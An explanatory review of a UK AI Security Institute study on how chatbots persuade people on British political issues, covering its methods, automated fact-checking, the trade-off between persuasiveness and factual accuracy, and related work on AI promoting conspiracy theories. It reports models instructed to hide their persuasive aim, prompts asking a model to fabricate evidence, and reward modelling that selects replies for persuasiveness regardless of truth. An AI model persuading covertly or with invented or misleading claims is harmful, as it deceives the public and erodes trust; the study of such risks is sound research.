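# Information density and factual accuracy in the UK AI Security Institute's study of AI persuasion

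## How the study was run and how its claims were counted and checked

Researchers and governments have worried for some years that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could shift public opinion on a large scale, and that they might do it with false information. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to change people's minds on British political questions, measured how far opinions moved, and checked the factual claims in the chatbots' messages. Their best-known finding is that chatbots persuaded most when they filled a conversation with factual-seeming claims, and that the models and instructions that persuaded most tended to produce less accurate claims. That finding depends on a count of claims and a rating of their accuracy, and software did nearly all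 the counting and rating.

The study came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* lists the institute's partners as the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *Science* published the paper on 4 December 2025. *Nature* published a related paper by some of the same authors that day, according to Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a news release from the publisher of *Science*.

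The team wanted to know whether larger models persuade better, how much extra training aimed at persuasion can help, and which strategies work. They considered accuracy as part of the question about strategies, since a model might persuade people by misleading them. The accepted manuscript, which has the slightly shorter title *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, has a supplement of about a hundred pages with the prompts, survey questions and full results.

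### One participant's path

Participants were adults in the UK, fluent in English, who came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They first wrote a few sentences on what they would change about the world, and a GPT-4 model screened out incoherent answers. The consent form told them that they might talk with an AI. They gave their age, education, party and similar details, and the survey software then drew a political statement at random, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

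Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three ratings was their opinion score. They also explained their view in a text box.

In the conversation that followed, the model had instructions, hidden from the participant, to win their support for the statement without revealing that aim. If the participant already agreed, the model was to strengthen that agreement. Conversations could last from 2 to 10 turns. Participants could leave after the second turn and still receive the full fee, but conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again, rated the conversation, and read a debrief explaining that an AI had written the messages.

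A control group answered the same political questions before and after talking with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, iPhones or working from home. In part of the first experiment, about a fifth of the controls read a short non-political text instead. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion after the conversation between the people the AI tried to persuade and the control group, in percentage points on the 0 to 100 scale. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 8.4 points. Their estimates adjust for each person's starting opinion, which reduces noise.

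### Three experiments

| | Dates | Participations | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 4 December 2024 to 12 January 2025 | 29,560 | Compare 13 models of very different sizes; collect GPT-4o conversations for later training |
| Study 2 | 7 March to 10 April 2025 | 27,605 | Test training aimed at persuasion |
| Study 3 | 17 April to 9 May 2025 | 19,812 | Compare four advanced models, including two versions of GPT-4o |

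The manuscript is slightly inconsistent about when data collection ended; its methods section gives 12 May. The total of 76,977 counts each participation separately. Prolific accounts indicate that 42,357 different people took part, so many joined more than one study. The July 2025 preprint, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, does not include the number of different people, and a few of its other figures differ slightly from those in the accepted version. Study 1 included two conversations per session, which helps explain why the experiments produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

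The team took 10 of the 707 issues from YouGov polls for the first part of Study 1 and used the other 697 everywhere else. They built the longer list by combining YouGov topics with policy positions that GPT-4o wrote, then filtered it by hand. They describe the set as politically balanced. They classified 49% of the stances as leaning towards Labour, 31% as leaning towards the Conservatives, and the rest as neutral.

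Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants in each experiment dropped out after assignment but before the final questions. The rate varied somewhat between models. When Hackenburg and colleagues used these participants' starting opinions in place of their missing final ones, the main results held.

### Models, prompts and training

The team used 19 models. The open ones came from the Qwen and Llama families, which outsiders can download and retrain. The commercial ones were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Grok-3 from xAI. The newest models date from spring 2025, and stronger ones have since surpassed all 19.

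Post-training is any training or adaptation that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. Ten of the open models received the same general post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size. Developers had already post-trained the commercial models, using methods that are not public. The study used two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, written here as GPT-4o (8/24) and GPT-4o (3/25). The team assumes that both are the same size, so a difference in their behaviour suggests an effect of post-training.

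Most conversations also came with one of eight prompts, assigned at random:

- The information prompt told the model to persuade with facts, evidence and new information, and to cite specific studies and experts.
- Deep canvassing meant drawing out the user's views and listening first, and arguing only afterwards.
- Storytelling relied on personal stories, supposedly from someone the model had recently talked to online.
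- The norms prompt had the model show that other people, especially in the user's own community, agree.
- Moral reframing tied the policy to the user's moral values.
- The debate prompt offered a stock of rhetorical devices from parliamentary debates.
- The "mega" prompt described all of these strategies and let the model mix them.
- The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

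The wording of the information prompt matters for what follows. The methods section describes it as focusing on "high-quality facts", but that phrase does not appear in the text that the models received. The actual prompt asks for compelling, new and relevant information, "presented clearly and authoritatively". It does not ask the model to invent anything, but it does not tell the model to stay accurate either. (A separate prompt in Study 2 did ask for fabrication, from one Llama model only.)

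Reward modelling was one of two further techniques aimed directly at persuasion. It used a second model to choose which replies participants saw, without changing the persuading model. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from Study 1, cut off at successive turns, to predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. The persuading model then wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn in Study 2, or 20 in Study 3, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted persuasion, regardless of whether it was true.

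Supervised fine-tuning changes the persuading model. The team discarded Study 1 conversations with the weakest persuaders and kept the quarter in which people had moved furthest beyond what their starting opinion, their background and the issue would predict. They then trained two Llama models to imitate 9,270 of these conversations. According to the supplement, the fine-tuned Llama models received none of the eight prompts used with the ordinary ones, so any comparison between them mixes the effects of fine-tuning and prompting.

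The software also randomised personalisation, meaning whether the system received information about the participant, such as the reasons they gave for their view. A condition is one combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation.

### From messages to claims to scores

A fact-checkable claim is a statement in an AI message that someone could check against evidence. GPT-4o determined which statements qualified, processing 668,823 messages one at a time and extracting 466,769 claims, or about seven for every ten messages. The prompt required it to skip anything very obvious or widely known and to write each claim so that it made sense alone, which meant including the country, the date and any source, and replacing phrases like "the proposal" with the proposal's name.

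Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in one conversation. Despite its name, it is not divided by word count, so longer conversations have more room for claims. But the number of messages does not explain why some prompts score high. Among the OpenAI models in Study 3, without personalisation, conversations averaged 6.7 AI messages under the information prompt and 8.0 under deep canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues describe no step for removing duplicates, so a claim that a model repeated in two messages presumably counts twice.

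Between 1 April and 18 May 2025, the team then rated every claim using gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. The model gave each claim an accuracy score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation and its sources. The instructions required a UK-specific check for claims that mentioned the UK. They did not let the model mark a claim as unverifiable, so it had to produce a score even when the search found nothing either way, and it is hard to know what such scores mean.

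A claim counts as accurate if it scores above 50. Claims scoring 45 and 55 may both be half right, but only the second counts as accurate, so "inaccurate" in the results covers a good deal more than outright falsehood. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate, and the average score was 77.

The team calculated the share within each conversation and then averaged across conversations to get each model's figure, so a conversation with one claim counts as much as one with thirty. The average leaves out conversations without any claims, since they have no share to calculate. Judging by the sample sizes in the supplement, this removes about a quarter of the Llama conversations in the main part of Study 2 from the accuracy analysis.

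The excluded conversations are also spread very unevenly across prompts. In Study 3, only about 7 of some 2,230 conversations under the information prompt had no claims, compared with roughly 4,100 of 15,660 under the other prompts. An accuracy comparison therefore covers nearly all of the information-prompt conversations but only about three quarters of the others. Leaving out conversations without claims is reasonable for measuring how reliable a typical claim was. It is less helpful for estimating how much false information people saw, because the people in those conversations saw none.

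### The human check

The team hired two professional fact-checkers, one through the KSJ fact-checking project and one through the freelance marketplace Upwork, to count the claims in each of 198 AI messages and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. The team averaged the two checkers' figures for each message and compared the averages with the software's figures. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would mean that changes in one set of figures were always proportional to changes in the other.

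The checkers agreed with each other less well, at 0.78 for counts and 0.67 for accuracy. On counts, one of them tracked GPT-4o very closely (0.93) and the other much less so (0.69). The accuracy scores show a similar split (0.84 and 0.69). On accuracy, the software matched each checker at least about as well as the other checker did, which is somewhat reassuring. But the human checks are themselves a rather loose standard, since two professionals reading the same message often differed about how many claims it contained and how true they were.

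The correlations probably overstate a little how well the software agrees with humans. The team picked messages so that claim counts spread evenly from 0 to 10 and average accuracy from 0 to 100. In the full data most claims score high, and it is harder to agree on the order of scores that are close together. The correlation would also stay at 0.84 if the software scored every message 10 points too low, but many claims would then fall below 50 and the share counted as accurate would drop. Hackenburg and colleagues do not report how often humans and software put the same claim on the same side of 50, which would settle this.

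A more serious limit is that all 198 messages came from Study 1 and were written by GPT-4o (8/24), which turned out to be among the most accurate models in the project. The human check included no messages from GPT-4o (3/25), GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, the models whose accuracy caused the most concern. This is perhaps less of a problem for the claim counts, since even Grok-3 under the information prompt made about 35 claims over roughly six messages, which is within the range the checkers covered. But if the newer models made different kinds of claims, such as more precise or more recent ones, nobody has shown that gpt-4o-search-preview judges their accuracy as a professional would.

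### A checker from the same family

Various versions of GPT-4o wrote many of the policy positions, argued for them, served as the reward model, extracted the claims and rated them. Hackenburg and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to see whether models followed their prompts. They found that the models mostly did, but warned that using one AI to evaluate another risks "a degree of circularity". The same warning applies to the accuracy scores, although the web searches and the human check offer some protection there.

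The scores only partly fit the worry that an OpenAI checker would favour OpenAI models. Grok-3 had the lowest share of accurate claims in Study 3, at 69%, but GPT-4o (3/25) had the next lowest, at 76%. In Study 2, GPT-4.5 scored 70%, below Meta's large Llama model at 77%. A narrower bias is harder to rule out. The checker might give higher scores to claims that resemble what GPT-4o would generate, which would help GPT-4o (8/24) against every other model. Re-rating a sample with a model from another developer would have tested this, but the paper reports no such test. Outsiders cannot easily run one because the raw conversations are not public, for privacy reasons.

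### The same model, two different scores

GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims was 70% in Study 2 and 81% in Study 3. Both studies used the same 697 issues and the same eight prompts, and the samples are far too large for chance to explain an 11-point gap. The share for GPT-4o (8/24) also rose, from 80% to 89%, so the cause was probably a change in the studies or the rating runs rather than in GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report both sets of figures but do not explain the shift.

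Models are best compared within a study. GPT-4.5 was less accurate than GPT-4o (8/24) by 10 points in Study 2 and by 8 in Study 3, so their ranking stayed the same even though their accuracy levels changed. An absolute figure, such as "GPT-4.5 gets 30% of its claims wrong", is much less reliable than the ranking.

The cutoff at 50 made the shift look larger. On the full scale, GPT-4.5's average score rose from 69 to 74 and GPT-4o (8/24)'s from 77 to 82, in each case about half the change seen with the cutoff. The authors say they repeated the accuracy analyses with the average score and got substantively the same results. This addresses the choice of cutoff but not errors in the scores themselves, since both versions use the same scores.

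GPT-4o and the human checkers might have shared a bias, such as seeing more claims in a certain style of writing, so the researchers also used a more independent measure that involved no claim extraction. After the conversation, participants had rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with "I feel like I learned a lot". With these ratings in place of the claim counts, more information still went with more persuasion. People who have just changed their minds may feel for that reason that they learned something, but it would be odd for two such different measures to agree if the counts were mostly noise. The accuracy scores have no equivalent check, because feeling informed doesn't show that the information was true. The only evidence on accuracy is the ratings from gpt-4o-search-preview and the 198 messages that two people checked.

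## How accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompts that produced more claims also moved opinions further, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. But models often became less accurate as they made more claims, so people who changed their minds had not necessarily learned something true.

Overall accuracy was decent. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims counted as accurate. But the share of accurate claims ranged from 40% for the smallest Qwen model to 89% for GPT-4o (8/24) in Study 3, and the same model could be much more or less accurate depending on its prompt.

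The evidence for a trade-off is that accuracy fell with each of three changes that increased persuasion: using the information prompt, replacing GPT-4o (8/24) with GPT-4o (3/25), and adding reward modelling to the Llama models. The size of the drop varied widely.

### The information prompt

The table covers the four models in Study 3, with and without reward modelling. Each cell gives the figure for the other seven prompts combined, then the figure for the information prompt.

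| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of accurate claims | Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (8/24) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 0.3 → 1.7 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (3/25) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 2.0 → 10.5 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 1.5 → 6.2 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 3.5 → 19.4 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

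Under the information prompt, all four models made more claims and were more persuasive but less accurate. The pattern was the same in Study 2, though accuracy was lower. It fell from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 and from 82% to 73% for GPT-4o (8/24).

For GPT-4o (3/25), multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate gives about 7 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones per conversation under the other prompts. Under the information prompt, it gives about 17 accurate claims and 10 or 11 inaccurate ones. People in the information-prompt conversations therefore received more than twice as many accurate claims and about five times as many inaccurate ones.

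These numbers are approximate because the shares are averages over conversations, not over claims. If conversations with many claims were less accurate than those with few, people saw more inaccurate claims than the table shows.

The software assigned prompts at random, so the prompt itself probably caused the drop. The accuracy figures leave out conversations without claims, which were much more common under the other prompts, but that seems unlikely to produce gaps of 16 or 28 points. The cutoff at 50 doesn't explain the drop either, because average scores on the full scale also fell, from 73 to 59 for GPT-4o (3/25) and from 69 to 46 for Grok-3.

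The reason accuracy fell is less clear. The information prompt asks for specific studies and experts, and a model may get a figure or citation wrong more easily than a general remark. A model that has to produce 28 claims may also run out of facts it knows well. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either explanation.

They also write that the most persuasive "prompting strategies" tended to produce the least accurate information. The plural slightly overstates the evidence, because the supplement compares the accuracy of the information prompt with that of the other seven as a group and gives no separate figures for those seven. Readers therefore can't tell whether the mega and debate prompts, which also persuaded better than the basic prompt, lowered accuracy too. The supplement makes the comparison only for OpenAI and xAI models, so the effect on the open models is also unknown.

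### Two versions of GPT-4o

In Study 3, GPT-4o (3/25) was 3.5 points more persuasive than GPT-4o (8/24), but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower (76% against 89%). The accuracy figures exclude conversations with reward modelling, and excluding those conversations also reduces the persuasion gap to about 3.2 points.

Even without the information prompt, GPT-4o (3/25) made over three times as many claims as GPT-4o (8/24). But the number of claims does not seem to explain all of the loss of accuracy. With the information prompt, GPT-4o (8/24) made 10.9 claims per conversation, slightly more than the 9.4 that GPT-4o (3/25) made under the other prompts, but it was more accurate (84% against 78%). This comparison is only suggestive, because both the model and the prompt differ.

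A general lesson is hard to draw from one pair of models, especially when the details of their post-training are secret. The newer version might have become more persuasive and less accurate for related reasons, or OpenAI might have made several changes with separate effects. The exact size of the accuracy gap is also less certain because the human fact-checkers saw messages only from GPT-4o (8/24).

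### Reward modelling on the Llama models

The researchers knew exactly what they had changed when they applied reward modelling to the Llama models. Reward modelling raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points and the number of claims per conversation by 1.2, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Reward modelling, which picked replies only for their predicted persuasiveness, made the conversations slightly less accurate, adding about two inaccurate claims in every hundred. The large sample makes this loss fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. It is also the easiest of the three results to attribute to a single cause, because the software assigned reward modelling at random, the underlying model stayed the same, and nobody told the model to say anything different.

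### The most persuasive settings combined

Someone who wanted to persuade as many people as possible would combine the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. To estimate the effect of combining them, the team trained a statistical model to predict how far each condition would move opinions. They then looked at the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The prediction for each conversation came from data that did not include it, so the method could not select people just because they happened to change their minds a lot.

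| | 500 conversations with the highest predictions | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 15.9 points | 9.4 points |
| Claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims | 30.0% | 16.0% |

The effect was 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand, compared with an average of 15.2. The same rough multiplication as before gives almost 7 inaccurate claims per person in the most persuasive conversations and about 1 in an average conversation. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly lower figures for the most persuasive conversations, with 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate.

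The average of 16.0% is lower than the 19% of claims that were inaccurate overall. The analysis leaves out the first conversation of Study 1, which used a different set of issues. Only that conversation included the small Qwen models, the least accurate in the project, so its absence probably explains at least part of the difference. The 30.0% is best compared with the 16.0%.

Combining all the methods added little. In Study 3, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt already reached 15.5 points of persuasion, making 22.3 claims per conversation, of which 28% were inaccurate. Anyone could therefore get most of the extra persuasion, and most of the extra inaccuracy, by giving a strong commercial model a short instruction to use facts.

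### Where the trade-off fails

Model size is the biggest exception, because larger models tended to be both more accurate and more persuasive. Among the open models with the same general post-training, using ten times as much computation for initial training went with about 5 points more accuracy and 1.8 points more persuasion. In Study 1, the smallest Qwen model was 40% accurate and moved opinions by 1.2 points, while the largest Llama model was 74% accurate and moved them by 8.7. Most of the gain in accuracy came among the smaller models, since a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) already reached 67%. Very small models are probably bad at both arguing and getting facts right.

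Among models post-trained by their developers, size did not reliably predict accuracy, and newer models were not always more accurate. In Study 2, GPT-4.5 was 70% accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier and trained with perhaps an eightieth of the computation. Even the small Llama model (71%) was about as accurate as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was about 3 points more persuasive than GPT-3.5, so this pair fits the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

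Post-training can also improve both accuracy and persuasiveness. Study 1 included two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with the research team's general post-training and one with the developer's own. The developer's version was more accurate (82% against 74%) and more persuasive (8.7 points against 6.3). Hackenburg and colleagues do not discuss this pair, but it is a natural counterpart to the two versions of GPT-4o because the model is the same size and only the post-training differs.

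Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 4.9 points, with no statistically significant change in persuasion (a gain of 0.3 points). The fine-tuned models also made slightly more claims, so making more claims does not necessarily reduce accuracy. They may have been imitating a more accurate model, since GPT-4o (8/24) probably wrote most of the conversations in the training set. They also received none of the eight prompts, which may have contributed to the improvement.

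The team also combined fine-tuning with reward modelling. With both, the large Llama model was 2.3 points more persuasive than its ordinary version, and the small one was 3.1 points more persuasive. The supplement gives no separate accuracy figure for the combination. If the two methods' effects on accuracy add up, the combined models were about 2.7 points more accurate than the ordinary ones.

In Study 3, reward modelling raised the commercial models' persuasion by 0.8 points with no measurable loss of accuracy. The share of accurate claims fell by 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.5. This does not rule out the trade-off seen in the Llama models, which lost about one point of accuracy for each point of persuasion they gained. At that rate, the commercial models would have lost about 0.8 points of accuracy, which is within the interval. In Study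 2, reward modelling did not measurably change either persuasion or accuracy in the commercial models.

Under the information prompt, Grok-3 was the least accurate of the four models in Study 3 but not the most persuasive. It made the most claims, about 35 per conversation, only 45% of which were accurate, and moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made 22 claims, 72% of them accurate, and moved opinions by 15.5 points. By the rough multiplication above, both models made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, but Grok-3 also made about 19 inaccurate ones and GPT-4.5 about 6.

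### A tendency, not a law

Two of the universities involved, Oxford and the London School of Economics (LSE), announced the trade-off in general terms. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), models that persuade better generally give people less reliable information. That is roughly true of the strongest commercial models, apart from Grok-3, but among the 13 models in Study 1, the more persuasive ones tended to be more accurate. The three least persuasive models were also the three least accurate, and the most accurate model, GPT-4o (8/24), was among the three most persuasive.

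LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) similarly states that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. But the researchers compared whole conversations and did not measure how persuasive any single argument was, so their results cannot show that less accurate arguments are more persuasive.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how regular this relationship is. In the abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues write that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy", but their discussion refers more cautiously to a "potential tradeoff". The cautious wording fits the results better, because there were exceptions and because the accuracy lost per point of persuasion varied too much between models to suggest a law. Under the information prompt, GPT-4.5 lost about 2 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion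 it gained, GPT-4o (8/24) about 3, GPT-4o (3/25) between 4 and 5, and Grok-3 about 10.

The trade-off is a tendency across conditions, strongest when someone pushes an already capable model to make many more claims. It might be partly avoidable, since neither the information prompt nor the reward model accounted for accuracy. A developer who selected replies for both persuasion and accuracy, which the study did not test, might lose much less accuracy or might have to give up the most persuasive replies.

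## Whether false claims persuade, and what this means for misinformation

The most persuasive conditions often contained more inaccurate claims, but the inaccurate claims may not have contributed to the persuasion. False claims might persuade better than true ones, because a model that ignores the facts can say whatever suits its case. Or making more claims might be what persuades people, and models might make more errors as they make more claims. Campaigners who insist on accuracy lose influence if falsehood itself persuades, but may lose very little otherwise.

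Hackenburg and colleagues write that their main results fit both explanations equally well. They ran two further tests and found some evidence that the inaccuracy was a by-product.

### A prompt that asked for fabrication

In about 3,600 conversations in Study 2, Llama 3.1 405B received one of two prompts at random. One was the usual information prompt, and the other told the model to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence, data and research findings whenever they would persuade better than the truth.

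The fabrication prompt lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 points. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than the information prompt's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.3 points).

This is a weak test, because the two sets of conversations hardly differed in accuracy. If a conversation has ten claims, a 2.5 percentage point drop in accuracy means one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Even if each inaccurate claim moved opinions a full point more than an accurate one, which would be a very large difference, the fabrication prompt would have added only a quarter of a point. The confidence interval doesn't rule that out.

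It is unclear why accuracy fell so little. Llama may not have lied much, even though it was allowed to, or the checker may have missed some made-up claims, since a web search can't easily show that an obscure study doesn't exist. The prompts also differed in more than honesty, because the information prompt includes practical advice that the fabrication prompt lacks, such as breaking complex information into smaller pieces.

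### Separating accurate from inaccurate claims

For the second test, the team took the average opinion change in every condition and fitted an equation with two inputs:

opinion change = constant + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

An extra accurate claim raises only the first count, so it is associated with a change of b. An extra inaccurate claim raises both counts, so it is associated with a change of b + c. If inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones, c should be positive.

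| Data | Extra accurate claim (b) | Extra inaccurate claim (b + c) | Difference (c), with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | +1.21 | −2.24 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Study 1, second conversation | +0.43 | +0.23 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Study 2 | +0.49 | +0.14 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Study 3 | +0.31 | +0.01 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

Additional inaccurate claims were associated with less opinion change than additional accurate ones in all four sets of data, and the difference was statistically significant in two. In Study 3, ten extra accurate claims were associated with about 3 points of opinion change, compared with about 0.1 points for ten extra inaccurate claims.

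The results for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 under the information prompt fit this pattern. Grok-3 made about as many accurate claims as GPT-4.5 and far more inaccurate ones, but it persuaded less.

These results don't show that false claims fail to persuade. The study randomized the conditions but not the number of false claims, and conditions with many false claims differ from the rest in other ways. Taken literally, the first row of the table means that each inaccurate claim pushed people more than 2 points away from the model's position. More likely, the smallest Qwen models made many errors and also argued badly.

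Study 3 had no models that weak, but the equation also assumes that each extra claim adds the same amount of persuasion. If the thirtieth claim adds less than the third, conditions with many claims will persuade less than the equation predicts. Those conditions also tended to have the highest number of inaccurate claims, so c could be negative even if people found true and false claims equally convincing. The regression is decent evidence against false claims being much more persuasive than true ones, but poor evidence that false claims had no effect.

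Some of the same researchers later found evidence pointing the other way on that second question. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against expert human persuaders and found the models more persuasive. The average number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If false claims did not persuade, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

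Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

These are also correlations, so they have much the same weakness as the earlier regression. Neither study suggests that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. Their results differ on whether inaccurate claims persuade less. Settling that would require an experiment that randomly varies the accuracy of claims while keeping their number and style the same.

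### When the conclusion itself is false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to such an experiment. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

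The table gives the average change in belief and the percentage of the model's claims in favour of the theory that were false. A claim counts as false here if it scored below 40 out of 100, a stricter test than the AISI study's cutoff of 50.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
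| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

The prompts explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the third row. Arguing for the truth did not consistently shift average belief more than arguing for a falsehood, but very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

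Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by more than 60% when it argued for the theory, but made little difference when it argued against it. Part of the cut came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but didn't try to, and belief fell. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's, so false claims probably accounted for some of the standard model's effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the instruction might also have made the model more hesitant, and Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately.

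GPT-5.2 was the only model that mostly refused to promote the theories. It complied in 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince.

Corrections worked well, though under very favourable conditions. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot might have lied to them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction came immediately, from a model that had the whole transcript, and few people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life would get a similar correction.

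Costello and colleagues and the AISI team can both be right, because they studied different kinds of question. On many policy issues, true facts support both sides. A model arguing for net zero can fill a conversation with accurate claims, so an invented one may add little. A model arguing that the moon landing was a hoax has far fewer true facts to use, so it runs short of material if it can't invent claims. False claims probably matter most when few true facts support the persuader's side.

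*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a related paper in *Nature*, describes experiments in which chatbots argued for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which involved more than 2,000 people, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate. In all three countries, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, so accuracy again depended on what a model had to argue for. These results don't show that the inaccurate claims persuaded anyone.

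### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test of the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy on models released in 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues prompted their AI persuaders to use information, so they couldn't show how much that approach reduces accuracy. They found that accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

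The information prompt may not make every newer model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used it in two experiments with 19,145 participants and models from 2025. In the second experiment, it appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking the chatbot's side from about 20 to 11 percentage points. Their main analysis did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the prompt also made GPT-5 less accurate.

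### What kind of misinformation to expect

The AISI results suggest that a campaign could spread misinformation without intending to deceive anyone. It could ask a chatbot to argue with facts and evidence and still send voters many false claims, since about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the study's most persuasive conversations. Beckwith makes the same point when he writes that optimising a model for influence "may inadvertently degrade accuracy". News coverage sometimes blurred the difference between inaccuracy and deception. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, wrote of "sometimes fabricated" information, but the accuracy scores can't distinguish an invention from an outdated figure or a misremembered study.

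Deliberate deception is still a risk, and small open models could make it harder to prevent. With reward modelling, the small Llama model became at least as persuasive as GPT-4o (8/24). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That is plausible, but their method was not especially cheap, since the reward model depended on OpenAI's training service and tens of thousands of paid conversations. A propagandist might find it easier to prompt a stronger open model well.

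True but one-sided claims can also mislead. When told to be accurate, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, even though most of its claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. All the persuasive conversations in the AISI study were one-sided by design, and its checker rated each claim separately, so a conversation could have misled someone even if every claim in it was accurate.

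*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on the two December 2025 papers, notes that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. By that standard, accurate claims for one side are not enough. The article's subheading refers to "an extensive threat of misinformation", which fairly describes how many inaccurate claims the models produced. But it goes further than the evidence on harm, because the AISI team asked participants about their policy opinions but not whether they had come to believe any of the false claims.

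Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, was more positive, calling the models' persuasiveness "a good thing". If people change their minds because of facts, AI persuasion could leave them better informed, but only if the facts are correct and people also hear the other side.

### Reach and persistence

The AISI participants were paid volunteers, which probably matters more for the size of the effects than for the comparisons between models and prompts. Weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education didn't change the key results. A bigger uncertainty is whether people would choose to have these conversations at all, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck". They cite a 2025 paper by Chen, Kalla and others as early evidence that the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in real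 life.

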